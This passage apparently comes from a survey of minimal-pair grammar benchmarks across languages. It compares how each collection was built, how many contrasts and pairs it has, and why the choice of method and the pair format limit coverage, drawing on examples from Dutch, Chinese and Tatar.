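*Evaluating the Linguistic Knowledge of Dutch Large Language Models* describes a similar but smaller project. It takes two to ten pairs for each of 13 phenomena from the website of a Dutch reference grammar and uses ChatGPT to extend each set to 50, with manual revision.

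In both Dutch projects, people still have to check what the model writes, so much of their work moves from writing to checking. Having a model do the checking too would save that labour, but *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* gives a reason not to.

Both projects used a model to produce more examples of contrasts that people had already chosen. This gives each contrast a more precise score and more varied vocabulary, but it doesn't add new areas of grammar. A model could also propose contrasts for linguists to check against the literature. This would widen coverage more directly, though the proposals might be skewed towards phenomena already well known from English.

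### Labour compared with other causes

The next table shows that collections made by more laborious methods often test at least as many contrasts as the others. This suggests that labour is not the main limit on coverage, though the contrasts are not strictly comparable because each team divided up grammar in its own way.

| Collection | Language | Method | Contrasts | Pairs | Pairs per contrast |
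|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBLiMP | Japanese | Taken from articles | 39 | 331 | 8 |
| LINDSEA | Indonesian | Written by linguists | 38 | 380 | 10 |
| QFrBLiMP | Quebec French | Arranged by hand from a language guide | 20 | 1,761 | 88 |
| BLiMP-NL | Dutch | Written by hand and extended by a model | 84 | 8,400 | 100 |
| UrBLiMP | Urdu | Edited sentences | 19 | 5,696 | 300 |
| ZhoBLiMP | Chinese | Templates | 118 | about 35,000 | 300 |
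| CLiMP | Chinese | Templates | 16 | 16,000 | 1,000 |
| SLING | Chinese | Treebank and templates | 38 | 38,000 | 1,000 |
| RuBLiMP | Russian | Edited sentences | 45 | 45,000 | 1,000 |
| BLiMP | English | Templates | 67 | 67,000 | 1,000 |
| MultiBLiMP | 101 languages | Automatic | 6 kinds of agreement | 128,321 | up to 100 per condition in each language |

JBLiMP covers about as many contrasts as SLING with less than a hundredth of the pairs, so labour seems to limit the number of pairs more than the number of contrasts. Labour can still narrow coverage indirectly, because a team that wants 1,000 pairs for every contrast must use a script and may then leave out whatever the script can't produce.

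Labour also doesn't fully explain the gaps that Warstadt and colleagues found in the studies before BLiMP. None of those studies tested agreement between words like "this" and their nouns, although changing "that chair" to "those chair" is at least as easy as changing a verb. Marvin and Linzen had already used templates, so researchers could produce pairs in bulk. Early researchers mainly wanted to know whether neural networks could track sentence structure, and a verb separated from its subject is a better test of that than two neighbouring words. Labour more plausibly explains the gaps in control, raising and ellipsis, where pairs require careful choices of verbs and sentence structures.

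The strongest evidence that the pair format limits coverage comes from BLiMP-NL. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues worked from all seven volumes of a detailed description of Dutch syntax and compiled what they call an almost exhaustive list of over 25 phenomena and 200 paradigms. They kept only paradigms in which one sentence becomes unacceptable at a particular word or short phrase. This critical region and at least the word before it had to be the same in both sentences. The final corpus has 84 paradigms, so it omits well over half of the contrasts the researchers had already identified. These conditions are stricter than BLiMP's in some ways, and a test that compares only whole sentences would not need all of them.

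Coverage also depends on the list of phenomena researchers start from. The Tatar benchmark *TatBLiMP* has 1,248 pairs, and a native speaker approved every one. *TatBLiMP* says that covering many phenomena requires building pairs by hand, because MultiBLiMP's method covers only agreement. But it adapted 15 of its 16 phenomena from a Turkish benchmark that itself followed the English BLiMP. Its "island" pairs turned out to test where a question word stands relative to a participle, which is quite different from what English island pairs test.

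The list also leaves out vowel harmony, which the creators say is among the first things a native speaker notices. The vowels of a Tatar suffix have to match those of the word, so the plural of *kitap* ("book") is *kitaplar* and not *kitaplär*. A script could easily generate such errors, but the benchmark excludes them because its unacceptable sentences may contain only real words. That rule limits coverage less in English, where suffixes don't have to harmonise. The creators propose a second set of pairs without the rule, in which the two forms would differ by a single sound.
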